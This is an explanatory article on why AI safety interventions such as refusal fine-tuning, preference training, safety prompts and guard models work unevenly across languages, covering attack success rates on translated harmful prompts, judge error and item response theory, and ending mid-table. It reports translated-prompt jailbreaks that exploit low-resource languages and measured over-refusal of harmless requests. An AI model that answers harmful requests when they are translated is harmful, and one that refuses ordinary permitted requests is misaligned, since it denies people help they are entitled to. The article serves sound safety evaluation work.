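# How the effects of AI safety interventions differ across languages, prompts and users

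## What does it mean for a safety intervention to work unevenly?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers want it to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, such as a request for instructions on making a weapon. The model is first trained to predict the next word across a vast body of text, but this training alone does not reliably produce that behaviour. A safety intervention is anything developers add to make the model's behaviour safer, such as further training, a standing instruction or a filter.

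*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes safety training as heavily focused on English and open safety data for other languages as scarce. But people also use the same models in Swahili and Korean, in customer service and in software tools. An intervention that works well for English chat requests may do little in these other settings, or even cause harm. Epidemiologists study the same problem in drugs, which can help the average patient but harm some, and much of the vocabulary for describing uneven effects comes from their field.

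### Four common interventions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals trains an existing model further on example prompts and answers, adjusting its parameters to make similar answers more probable. Harmful prompts are paired with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. The harmless examples are included because a model trained only on refusals learns to refuse too much. In Neuwinger and colleagues' training mix, refusals made up about a tenth of the training signal, and answers to harmless requests, many of them phrased like harmful ones, made up about a sixth. The rest was general instruction data.

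Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form, makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Neuwinger and colleagues had the model write the candidate answers after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a second model label them. The preferred answer was a refusal if the prompt was harmful and a helpful reply if it was harmless. In the set they describe in detail, harmless prompts accounted for more than ten times as many pairs as harmful ones, because the model hardly ever complied with a harmful prompt after SFT and so produced few answers that could serve as the rejected one. DPO here therefore mainly corrects excessive refusal.

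A safety instruction, such as one telling the model to act on certain ethical principles, can go in the system prompt, the text that an operator places before the conversation. It doesn't change the model's parameters. Neither does a guard model, which is a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe and can block them. Researchers also use such classifiers as judges in evaluations. A judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as unsafe.

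### Two outcomes

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive an unsafe answer. A model that refused every request would get the best possible score, 0%, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

Two models can give unsafe answers equally often but differ widely in how often they refuse harmless prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues translated harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set, into 59 languages. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, two openly available models, each gave an unsafe answer to 0.4% of the translated requests. On harmless prompts built from the same sentence frames, Qwen refused 3.5% and GPT-OSS 31.8%. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because safety experts fluent in the languages agreed with the label "harmless" for only 65% of the prompts they checked. But both models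 faced the same prompts, so mislabeling is unlikely to explain the ninefold difference.

A safety intervention can be uneven in how much it reduces attack success or in how much it increases over-refusal. For example, it may cut attack success equally in two languages but raise over-refusal in only one.

### Levels, effects and interactions

The claim that a model is less safe in Thai than in English differs from the claim that safety training did less in Thai than in English, though people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. The first compares the level of safety in the two languages, which takes one measurement per language. The second compares how much the training changed safety in each language, which takes four measurements, one with the training and one without it for each language.

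Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, another open model in the same study, gave unsafe answers to none of the English HarmBench requests and to 13.7% of the translated ones. Its safety training may have done almost nothing outside English, or it may have lowered the rate there from, say, 60% to 13.7%. Only testing an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before the safety training, could show which happened.

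Let $r_g(1)$ be the rate in group $g$ with the intervention and $r_g(0)$ the rate without it. A group can be a language, a kind of request, a set of users or a deployment. The effect in the group is

$$E_g = r_g(1) - r_g(0)$$

and the interaction between groups A and B is the difference of two effects:

$$I = E_B - E_A$$

Both outcomes are better when lower, so a negative effect is an improvement, and a negative interaction means that B improved more than A. The same four numbers in another order give

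$$I = [r_B(1) - r_A(1)] - [r_B(0) - r_A(0)]$$

which is the gap after the intervention minus the gap before it. An intervention with zero interaction works equally well in both languages, in this sense, and leaves B exactly as far behind as it was.

The feature that separates the groups is called the moderator. It can belong to the request, language, user or deployment, and the size or direction of the effect depends on it. The term is ambiguous because a moderator may cause the difference in effect or only be associated with it. Bansak (2018), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, illustrates this with an invented training programme for civil servants that improves public services more in towns that already have many civil servants. That fact is enough for an official deciding where to run the programme next. An official who wonders whether hiring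 more civil servants would make the programme work better also needs to know whether staffing causes the difference, since staffing may only go along with wealth or good administration. Bansak defines the causal version by the same difference of differences, but for a single town under both levels of staffing, which nobody can observe directly. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give the example of a drug that works better in people with one hair colour. A doctor may use hair colour to choose patients, but dyeing a patient's hair will not make the drug work better.

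Language is easier to study than most moderators because a researcher can translate one request into ten languages and keep its intent roughly fixed, whereas nobody can assign a user a different nationality. Even so, switching from English to Swahili changes several things at once, including the vocabulary, the quality of the translation and the amount of training data in the language. A difference in an intervention's effect between languages therefore shows where the intervention falls short without identifying the cause.

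### A fine-tuned Llama on MultiJail

MultiJail (Deng et al., 2024) consists of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, with the languages grouped into three tiers by how much training text is available. Neuwinger and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training, before and after applying their own SFT and DPO. The table gives attack success rates, and its last two columns are calculated from the others.

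| Languages | Before | After | Change in percentage points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.6% | 0.0% | −1.6 | 100% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 1.4% | 0.4% | −1.0 | 71% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 4.1% | 0.5% | −3.6 | 88% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 4.3% | 1.7% | −2.6 | 60% |

Whether the training helped the low-resource languages less than English depends on how the reduction in unsafe answers is measured. The rate of unsafe answers fell by 2.6 percentage points in the low-resource languages and 1.6 in English, so the interaction is −1.0 and the gap between them narrowed from 2.7 points to 1.7. In relative terms, the training helped the low-resource languages less, because it removed three fifths of their unsafe answers and all of the English ones.

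Part of the disagreement arises because rates can't fall below zero. English started at 1.6%, so no intervention could have reduced its rate by more than 1.6 points, while languages that started with higher rates had room for larger absolute reductions.

The English result also depends on only five prompts. Five of 315 (1.6%) drew an unsafe answer before the intervention and none did after, which is compatible with a true rate afterwards of up to about 1%. If two English prompts had still drawn unsafe answers, the relative reduction would have been 60%, the same as in the low-resource languages. The low-resource tier has 945 prompts, but these are the same 315 requests translated into three languages. The ranking of the tiers also changed during training. After SFT and before DPO, the medium-resource languages had improved least in relative terms. The absolute rates also depend on the judge,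 and Neuwinger and colleagues warn that theirs are not comparable with other published MultiJail results.

MultiJail contains no harmless prompts, so over-refusal has to be measured with other tests of the same model. On the harmless HarmBench variants, the refusal rate changed little in English (from 6.4% to 5.8%) or on average in other languages (from 4.5% to 5.3%), but in Bengali it rose from 0.3% to 10.6%. On OR-Bench, an English set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of those prompts should be refused. Some of the gain on MultiJail may therefore come from the model refusing more in general, and the effect on harmless prompts differs by language.

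### Why the scale matters, and which one to use

Statisticians call a comparison in percentage points additive and a comparison of ratios multiplicative. VanderWeele and Knol show that if the intervention and the moderator both affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of these scales, which explains the MultiJail puzzle. A training run that cut attack success by 60% in every language would show no interaction in ratios, but it would lower the English rate by about 1.0 percentage point and the low-resource rate by 2.6. A run that lowered both rates by the same number of points would produce different ratios. Reporting that "language moderates the effect" without naming the scale therefore tells readers little more than that language and training both matter.

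Comparisons based on ratios depend on what one counts. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, quote a 1958 medical article by Sheps on the need to decide "whether we shall count the failures or the successes". On MultiJail, the low-resource languages gained least when the ratio is based on unsafe answers. When it is based on safe answers, English gained less than they did, because its safe answers rose from 98.4% to 100%, a factor of 1.016, while theirs rose from 95.7% to 98.3%, a factor of 1.027. The percentage-point comparison is the same either way, apart from its sign.

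Percentage points are the right unit for deciding where to spend limited effort. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with drugs against high blood pressure, which cut the risk of stroke to 0.6 times its former value in patients at both moderate and mild risk. Doctors must treat 13 patients at moderate risk to prevent one stroke, but 167 at mild risk. The equivalent on MultiJail is one unsafe answer avoided for about every 63 harmful requests in English and every 38 in the low-resource languages. An operator would then multiply these rates by the number of harmful requests that arrive in each language, and may well find that the intervention prevents more unsafe answers in English. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction* (2023) reports that a 2007 guideline for reporting observational studies recorded a consensus that absolute risks are better suited to public-health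 and clinical decisions.

Ratios are more useful for studying how an intervention works. If training teaches a model to recognise harmful intent, but the model fails to recognise it in a certain share of Swahili requests, the relative reduction reflects that share whatever the starting rate was. *Anterior Modifiers in the Emergence of Neurodevelopmental Disorders (AMEND)*, a review of common developmental disorders, adopts the multiplicative scale for a similar reason.

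Predicting the effect in an untested language is harder. Suppose its attack success rate is 10% before training. The rate would fall to 7.4% if the low-resource languages' drop of 2.6 points carries over, or to about 4% if their relative reduction does. Colnet and colleagues show that differences are generally easier to carry over to a new population, because one needs to account only for the features that change the effect, not for those that change only the starting rate. They also describe a case where the ratio is the natural measure, roughly when a treatment can only prevent bad outcomes and prevents a fixed share of them. Refusal training might work this way. But the differences and ratios in the MultiJail results are both far from constant, so the table gives little reason to trust either forecast.

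Neither scale helps much in deciding whether to release a model in a given language. That decision depends on the rate after the intervention (1.7% versus 0.0%), however it was reached. The same is true of defence against a determined attacker, who can translate a request and will use whichever language has the highest remaining rate.

VanderWeele and Knol recommend that researchers report interactions on both the additive and multiplicative scales, and preferably report the underlying rates too. But in a sample of 75 epidemiological studies that they cite, 61% examined interactions and only one study gave an additive measure. They suspect this is for convenience, because the standard software for yes-or-no outcomes gives a multiplicative estimate by default. Researchers who use the same software to analyse model refusals will also get a multiplicative estimate by default.

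### Differences of size and reversals

The effect has the same sign in all four rows of the MultiJail table. In a reversal, which statisticians call a qualitative interaction, the intervention helps one group and harms another. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) distinguishes reversals from differences in size by whether a change of scale could remove the interaction. A change of scale can sometimes remove a difference in size but never a reversal, because an improvement remains an improvement on any sensible scale. The paper's example is a type of hormone therapy that was associated with a higher risk of cancer of the womb lining among women of normal weight (1.54 times the risk of non-users) and a lower risk among obese women (0.67 times). Berrington de González and Cox consider reversals relatively rare and advise formally testing whether chance could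 have produced one.

A reversal, where an intervention improves an outcome for some people and worsens the same outcome for others, is also different from a trade-off. If an intervention lowers attack success but raises over-refusal in every language, the operator can weigh that trade-off once for all users.

That is why reversals matter most for deployment. When an intervention helps every group but to different degrees, the operator can switch it on everywhere and add protection where it helps least. VanderWeele and Knol point out that a reversal changes the decision even when resources are unlimited, because some groups are better off without the treatment. An average can hide a reversal. After SFT, over-refusal by the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on one of Neuwinger and colleagues' test sets fell from 12.9% to 6.0% in English but rose from 3.1% to 20.2% across the other languages. If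 nine in ten harmless requests were in English, the overall rate would fall by about 4.5 percentage points, even though speakers of the other languages, taken together, would meet more than six times as many refusals as before. The rise is well beyond the margin of error, but the fall in English is less certain because the confidence intervals before and after SFT overlap.

An intervention's effect on attack success can also reverse between languages. SFT and DPO together lowered the success rate of attacks on this Olmo model in 58 of the 59 languages into which Neuwinger and colleagues had translated HarmBench. In Amharic, the rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though the training data included Amharic. This single exception should be treated with some caution, because comparing enough groups will produce some odd results by chance.

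The most striking reported reversal involves safety instructions in the prompt. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated conversations among groups of ten language-model agents and varied how many of them carried a safety instruction. As more agents carried it, the score on an index of harmful group behaviour fell by 1.84 standard deviations in English but rose by 0.77 in Japanese. In a larger experiment with 16 languages, eight showed the intended improvement and the other eight showed no effect or a worsening. Fukui registered the studies in advance, which makes the results more credible. But this is a preprint by a single author, the Japanese result in the first experiment only just reached statistical significance (p = .038), and the index combines several behaviours, so it cannot be used as a measure of attack success. When Fukui repeated the comparison with three families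 of models, the improvement in English appeared in all of them, but the worsening in Japanese depended on the model.

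## How much of a gap between languages comes from the translation and the judge?

To measure attack success in Swahili, someone has to translate the harmful prompts, usually from English, and a judge has to decide which answers are unsafe. Either step can create a gap between languages or hide one. The translation may change the prompt's meaning, and the judge may make more mistakes in Swahili than in English. A model that doesn't understand the prompt may also give a useless answer, which counts as safe.

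Rates of unsafe answers differ widely between studies even in English, where translation plays no part. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the English MultiJail prompts before they trained it further. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, report 10.2% for the same model and test. Chance can't explain the difference between five unsafe answers and about 32, so it must come from the judge or from how each team ran the model.

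### Prompts that change in translation

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had native speakers compare 945 MultiJail prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali with the English originals. The speakers rated 40 of the translations (4%) as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. In Bengali, a request to hot-wire a car had become a question about warming one up, and a question about selling drugs had become one about selling medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink had become one about secretly drinking it.

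Such a mistranslation can push the measured rate in either direction. Explaining how to warm up a car is harmless, so a judge that uses the translated prompt will count the answer as safe, making Bengali look safer than it is, while a judge that uses the English original may count the same answer as unsafe. GPT-5.2, which Zhang and colleagues used as their judge, labelled 57% of the answers to the Bengali car prompt unsafe, though some models may have inferred the original request and helped with it.

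Damaged prompts also dilute the measured effect of an intervention. If a share $m$ of the prompts have lost their harmful meaning, and safety training does not change the answers to them, the measured effect is $1-m$ times the effect on the intact prompts. With 4% of the prompts damaged, a true fall of 10 percentage points would appear as 9.6, a negligible difference.

Other translations start out with many more errors. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety. It reports that the Bengali translations in LinguaSafe, a benchmark in 12 languages, had an error rate of 71% before language models and human revisers cut it to 12%. Not every error removes the harm from a prompt, but an error rate of 71% could make the prompts much less harmful overall. Safety training can also interfere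 with translation. When the SafetyBench team tried to translate its Chinese and English benchmark with ChatGPT, the model refused some unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers. The team switched to a commercial translation service, but still dropped a whole category of politically sensitive questions because the Chinese and English answers diverged.

The alternative is to have native speakers write the prompts. Mustafa and Wu count eight benchmarks written entirely by native speakers and 25 that mix native writing with translated or machine-written text, but these labels are rough. When Wu rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the two agreed only slightly better than chance on how native the data were (a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they tightened their definitions afterwards.

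Native prompts can expose failures that formal translations miss. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, found that models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in local languages such as Javanese. However, this work takes many people and a lot of money. AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions to build, and another project paid its translators between 19 and 54 dollars an hour.

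Native prompts also make languages harder to compare, because a gap may only mean that the prompts in one language were harder. Even within one language, results can vary widely with the choice of prompts. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 53% of the prompts in FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark built around local values, but to only 1.6% and 3.1% in two simpler Chinese sets. Matched translations are therefore better for comparing languages, and native prompts are better for estimating how safe a model is in one of them.

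### What judge error does to a measured effect

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the judge labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it labels safe. If the true rate of unsafe answers is $r$, the judge reports the rate

$$p = \text{sens}\cdot r + (1-\text{spec})(1-r)$$

The first term counts the unsafe answers that the judge catches and the second counts its false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, rearrange this relationship, which comes from the study of medical tests, into

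$$p = (\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)\,r + (1-\text{spec})$$

Now suppose that the judge is equally accurate before and after an intervention. The last term is the same both times and cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

$$p(1)-p(0) = (\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)\,[r(1)-r(0)]$$

The measured effect is the true effect multiplied by Youden's index, $J$. This index is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that labels answers at random.

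In the following invented example, safety training halves the true rate of unsafe answers in both languages. The judge has a specificity of 0.98 in both, but misses more unsafe answers in Swahili.

| Language | Sensitivity | True rate | Measured rate | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.95 | 20% to 10% | 20.6% to 11.3% | 9.3 points |
| Swahili | 0.70 | 20% to 10% | 15.6% to 8.8% | 6.8 points |

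The judge has made the effect of training look 2.5 points smaller in Swahili than in English, although the true effects are equal. It has also made the model look safer in Swahili than in English, both before and after training. A researcher who compared only the safety levels would see no problem in Swahili, while one who compared the training effects would conclude that the training had partly failed there.

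The judge's errors distort ratios less in this example. The measured relative reductions are 45% and 44%, because missed unsafe answers lower the rates before and after training by the same proportion. False alarms don't cancel this way, and they distort ratios most when the true rate is low. If training cut the true English rate from 2% to 0.5%, a reduction of 75%, the same judge would measure a fall from 3.9% to 2.5%, or 36%.

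As long as $J$ is positive and does not change, judge error can shrink an effect but cannot reverse it. A rise in unsafe answers like the one Neuwinger and colleagues measured in Amharic would need another explanation, such as chance or a change in the judge's accuracy. Training could change that accuracy by altering the kind of answer the judge sees, for instance if more answers open with a refusal and then give some of the harmful detail.

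Shin and Hwang's results show how much the choice of judge can matter. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,000 English safety examples. Two judges, Google's general model Gemma 3 and Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard, then labeled its MultiJail answers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

| Language | Judge | Before | After | Change in points | Relative reduction |
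|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Gemma 3 | 37.8% | 11.8% | −26.0 | 69% |
| Korean | Qwen3Guard | 36.1% | 12.4% | −23.7 | 66% |
| Swahili | Gemma 3 | 55.9% | 33.4% | −22.5 | 40% |
| Swahili | Qwen3Guard | 14.7% | 10.3% | −4.4 | 30% |

Measured in points, the English training helped almost as much in Swahili as in Korean when Gemma was the judge, but less than a fifth as much when Qwen3Guard was. The relative reductions are closer together, and the training helped less in Swahili with either judge.

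To see which judge was more accurate, Shin and Hwang had people label the answers to 50 prompts in each language. Qwen3Guard's labels matched theirs on all 50 in Korean, 43 each in Bengali and Telugu, and 35 in Swahili. Gemma's matched less often in every language, with 44 in Korean and 32 in Swahili. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen3Guard's accuracy runs from 56% to 81% in Swahili and from 93% to 100% in Korean. Its accuracy is almost certainly lower in Swahili than in Korean, but the sample is too small to show whether its accuracy in Swahili is close to chance or about 80%.

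The human labels may also be unreliable, because GPT-5 translated every answer into Korean before anyone labelled it. A bad translation could make a correct judge look wrong. Shin and Hwang also give only overall accuracy, which isn't enough to work out $J$. If 30% of the answers were unsafe, a judge that called everything safe would be right 70% of the time, but its $J$ would be zero and it would never detect any effect. The check also leaves the level of safety in Swahili uncertain. If the two judges' error rates also held for the untrained model's Swahili answers, the model's true rate of unsafe answers could be anywhere from about 20% to 45%.

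### Correcting for the judge with human labels

If sensitivity and specificity are known, the formula for the measured rate can be solved for the true one:

$$\hat r = \frac{p + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the invented Swahili example, it corrects the measured 15.6% to (0.156 − 0.02)/0.68 = 20%, and the measured 8.8% to 10%. Dividing the measured fall of 6.8 points by 0.68 gives the corrected effect directly, 10 points.

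Estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity requires people who read the language to label a sample of answers, so that their labels can be compared with the judge's. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's margin of error assuming that this sample is independent of the answers under test and that $J$ is not zero.

The labelled sample has to be fairly large. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, about 200 labelled answers, half safe and half unsafe, bring the confidence interval for a single rate below 10 points. That is still as wide as the whole effect in the invented example. Unsafe answers are also hard to find when a model is fairly safe. At a true rate of 5%, 200 randomly chosen answers would include only about ten unsafe ones, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Even with 50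 unsafe Swahili answers, a sensitivity of 0.70 would be uncertain by about 0.13 either way, so the corrected fall could be anything from 8.4 to 12.3 points before counting other sources of error. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then labelling more of whichever kind of answer contributes more to the uncertainty.

Estimating the judge's accuracy only in English and applying it to every language saves money, but it can enlarge a false gap between languages. In the invented example, it would correct the English fall from 9.3 to 10 points but the Swahili fall only from 6.8 to 7.3, so the false interaction would grow slightly, from 2.5 points to 2.7. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies the same shortcut across models rather than languages. One judge had a $J$ of 0.38 on biology answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those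 by Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler corrected both models' biology scores with the same accuracy estimates, the better model could appear worse with high statistical confidence. The bias from sharing estimates grows in proportion to $1/J$, so it is likely to be worst in languages where the judge is weakest. Fiedler used exam questions, not safety tests, but the algebra is the same. This is a reason to label answers from every language when evaluating a safety intervention and, if possible, from both before and after training.

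Such samples also allow another method, PPI++. It starts from the rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rate on all answers and its rate on the sample. Suppose people call 22% of a Swahili sample unsafe, and the judge calls 17% of the sample and 15.6% of all answers unsafe. The sample then seems to contain slightly too many unsafe answers, and the full adjustment lowers the estimate to 20.6%. In practice, PPI++ scales the adjustment to reduce random error. Fiedler found that it performed better than Rogan–Gladen when the judge was poor. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays valid when the labelled sample has a different mix of safe and unsafe answers from the test, provided the judge's accuracy depends only on whether an answer is safe or unsafe. Taking a random sample from each language and checkpoint largely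 avoids that mismatch, so PPI++ is the safer choice here if the labels are affordable.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of a large archive of language-processing papers and found 33 that used a language model to judge outputs in multilingual or low-resource settings. Only four concerned safety or toxicity, and only one combined the verdicts of several judges. More than half compared the judge with human or reference labels, but the review counted papers that did this in only one language, even if they used the judge in several.

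### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

Correction makes the rates more accurate, but a high rate in Javanese could still come from weak models, prompts that draw unsafe answers from any model, the language itself, or particular prompts that changed in translation. Zhang and colleagues try to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the students are models and the questions are harmful prompts. A prompt is "hard" if it tends to draw unsafe answers.

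They write the probability that model $j$ gives a safe answer to prompt $i$ in language $L$ as

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The terms are:

- $\theta_j$, the model's general robustness;
- $\delta_{jL}$, how much more or less robust this model is in language $L$ than in English;
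- $\beta_i$, how hard the prompt is in English;
- $\gamma_L$, how much harder the language makes prompts in general;
- $\tau_{iL}$, how much harder this prompt is in this language than everything else predicts;
- $\alpha_i$, how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero by definition. In an invented example, a model has a robustness of 1 and a prompt has a hardness of −1 and an $\alpha$ of 1, so the model answers safely with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. In a language with $\gamma$ = 0.5, the probability drops to 82%. If the prompt also has a $\tau$ of 1.5 in that language, the probability drops to 50%.

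Specialists in testing call a gap like $\tau$ differential item functioning, which means that a question is harder for one group than for another even among people of equal ability. For example, an arithmetic problem about baseball scores might be harder for pupils who have never seen the game.

The answers alone are not enough to separate $\gamma$ from $\tau$. If every prompt were half a unit harder in Bengali, setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 and every $\tau$ to 0 would give the same predictions as setting $\gamma$ to 0 and every $\tau$ to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts, which should keep the same relative hardness in every language, and kept their $\tau$ close to zero. To choose them, they discarded prompts that almost always or almost never drew safe answers, then took those whose behaviour differed least between English and the other languages. For the remaining prompts,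 a statistical penalty pulls $\tau$ towards zero unless the data clearly support a larger value.

The choice of anchors is the weakest part of the method. In simulations where half the prompts had a gap, split evenly between easier and harder, only 4% of the chosen anchors had one. When all the gaps ran in the same direction, the share was 60%, worse than choosing at random. A simulation that resembled the real data gave 27%, but it relied on gaps estimated with the same anchors. If translation made most prompts harder in Javanese, for example, the anchors would include some of those prompts, and the estimated effect of the language would include part of the change caused by translation.

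Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers to each of the 315 MultiJail prompts in each of ten languages from 61 model configurations, about 1.9 million answers in all. The configurations are 16 commercial models, mostly the smaller and faster versions, each run at up to four levels of randomness. To test the item response model, they hid a fifth of the results and used the model to predict them. It ranked a safe result above an unsafe one 94% of the time, compared with 89% when they left out $\tau$. The prompt-specific gaps therefore recur across models and are not just noise.

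Translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in these gaps. This figure comes from a correlation of roughly −0.10 between $\tau$ and automatic scores of translation quality, which agree poorly with native speakers' ratings (correlations of 0.09 in Chinese and 0.29 in Bengali). The native speakers' own ratings correlated even more weakly with $\tau$, at −0.01. But only 4% of the prompts they rated were badly translated, so bad translations couldn't explain much of the overall variation even if each had a large effect. Badly translated prompts had an average $\tau$ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones, and Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the most extreme gaps. The 1% figure therefore applies to a test set with mostly sound translations and can't be assumed to hold for unchecked machine translations.

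Mistranslation doesn't fully explain even the most extreme case. Seven of the 15 largest gaps come from translations of the car prompt, each into a different language. The Bengali version is one of the six severe mistranslations, but the Thai version is not, and its gap is nearly as large. Perhaps the English wording is unusually good at triggering refusals, and even a decent translation loses that effect. Native speakers also examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to American social security numbers. Because the sample is small, Zhang and colleagues treat such mismatches only as a plausible contributor to the gaps.

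Judge error seems to contribute modestly to the gaps between languages. Zhang and colleagues had Claude and Gemini models relabel 9,450 answers that GPT-5.2 had judged. The three judges disagreed on 17.7% of the answers to the 100 prompt-language pairs with the largest gaps, compared with 9.8% of the rest, and they disagreed more often in Javanese than in English. But the correlation between gap size and disagreement was only about 0.10. The judges could also share errors, which would not show up as disagreement. The human check was more limited. Two authors labelled 30 answers per language, using machine translation for most languages. They agreed with GPT-5.2 on all 30 Swahili answers, but with a sample that small, the true disagreement rate could still be up to about 12%.

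### Models that are least safe in English

The study's most surprising result is that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. These are all 16 from Grok, xAI's family of models, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Most are the same few models at different settings, so they are not independent cases. With one setting per model, six of 16 models were least safe in English. The pattern is also much stronger in some families than in others. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones, whereas DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, which leaves little room for a difference between languages. GPT models often showed the more familiar pattern, with their highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

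Every model received the same prompts, so translation could explain Grok's result only if the prompts lost some of their force outside English for Grok but not for GPT. Zhang and colleagues also found English to be the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a separate, machine-translated benchmark. Eight Grok configurations dropped out of this group on XSafety, and eight GPT configurations joined it. The reversal therefore appears with more than one set of prompts, though which models show it depends partly on the prompts used.

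The judge, GPT-5.2, could explain the gap only if it missed far more unsafe answers in Bengali than in English. If Grok's true rate of unsafe answers were 22% in both languages and the judge made no false alarms, GPT-5.2 would have to miss 44% of the unsafe Bengali answers. Zhang and colleagues read 300 prompt-answer pairs from the configurations that were least safe in English and confirmed the labels. The English answers complied in detail, while those in low-resource languages were short refusals.

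A model may also give useless answers because it doesn't understand the prompts. If this happens for a share $c$ of the prompts in a language such as Javanese, the measured rate of unsafe answers falls by that share. The effect of safety training shrinks too, because those answers were already safe. The reduction in unsafe answers is real, unlike one caused by a judge's mistakes, because the person asking gets no harmful help. But it may disappear when the next version of the model understands the language better, and a developer who mistook it for successful refusal training would be unprepared.

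Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, to flag answers showing that Grok had not understood the prompt. It flagged 4.0% of cases in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and 0.7% in Bengali. It also flagged 0.6% in English, which Grok plainly understands, so some of the flagged answers are probably false alarms. Excluding all flagged answers and those blocked by the provider raised the Javanese rate of unsafe answers from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% in English. The check catches only obvious failures, such as a request to rephrase the prompt in another language. If a model half understood a prompt and refused because it recognised one alarming word, the check would count it as having understood.

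The reversal is therefore probably real for Grok, though Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for it. But they tested only finished models, so the reversal is a difference in levels after training and doesn't show in which language safety training had more effect. Fitting the item response model to checkpoints from before and after the training would settle this, because the change in $\delta_{jL}$ would measure how much more or less effect the training had in each language than in English. Outsiders could do this only for models with published checkpoints, and all 16 in this study are commercial models that Zhang and colleagues could test only from the outside.

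## Does safety training carry over from one language to another?

To find out whether safety training carries over, several teams have tested the same model before and after it, in up to 60 languages.

*The Language Barrier* (Shen et al., 2024) found that alignment training helped high-resource languages more than low-resource ones. *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) found that preference training in English alone made models less toxic in many languages. Both findings can be right, because the two studies used different models and training data and measured different outcomes. Shen and colleagues counted harmful answers to malicious requests, while Li, Yong and Bach measured how often a model continued a piece of text in a toxic way.

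Fine-tuning can make a model comply with fewer harmful requests but write more toxic continuations. When Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned Apertus-8B-Instruct, an open Swiss model, its attack success rate on translated HarmBench requests fell from 10.3% to 3.0%. But its score on PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual test of toxic continuations, rose from 4.7 to 11.7, where lower is better. Preference training afterwards brought that score down to 5.8.

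### Training on refusals in 44 languages

The largest before-and-after comparison also comes from Neuwinger and colleagues. They took 2,000 harmful English prompts, replaced the words that made them harmful with blanks, and translated these templates to build MSafeTemp, a training set in 44 languages including English. They then filled the blanks with harmful or harmless words to make matching prompts of both kinds. They used the HarmBench requests only for testing. The table gives averages over 60 languages for four models that already had safety training from their developers.

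| Model | Attack success: before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Over-refusal: before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
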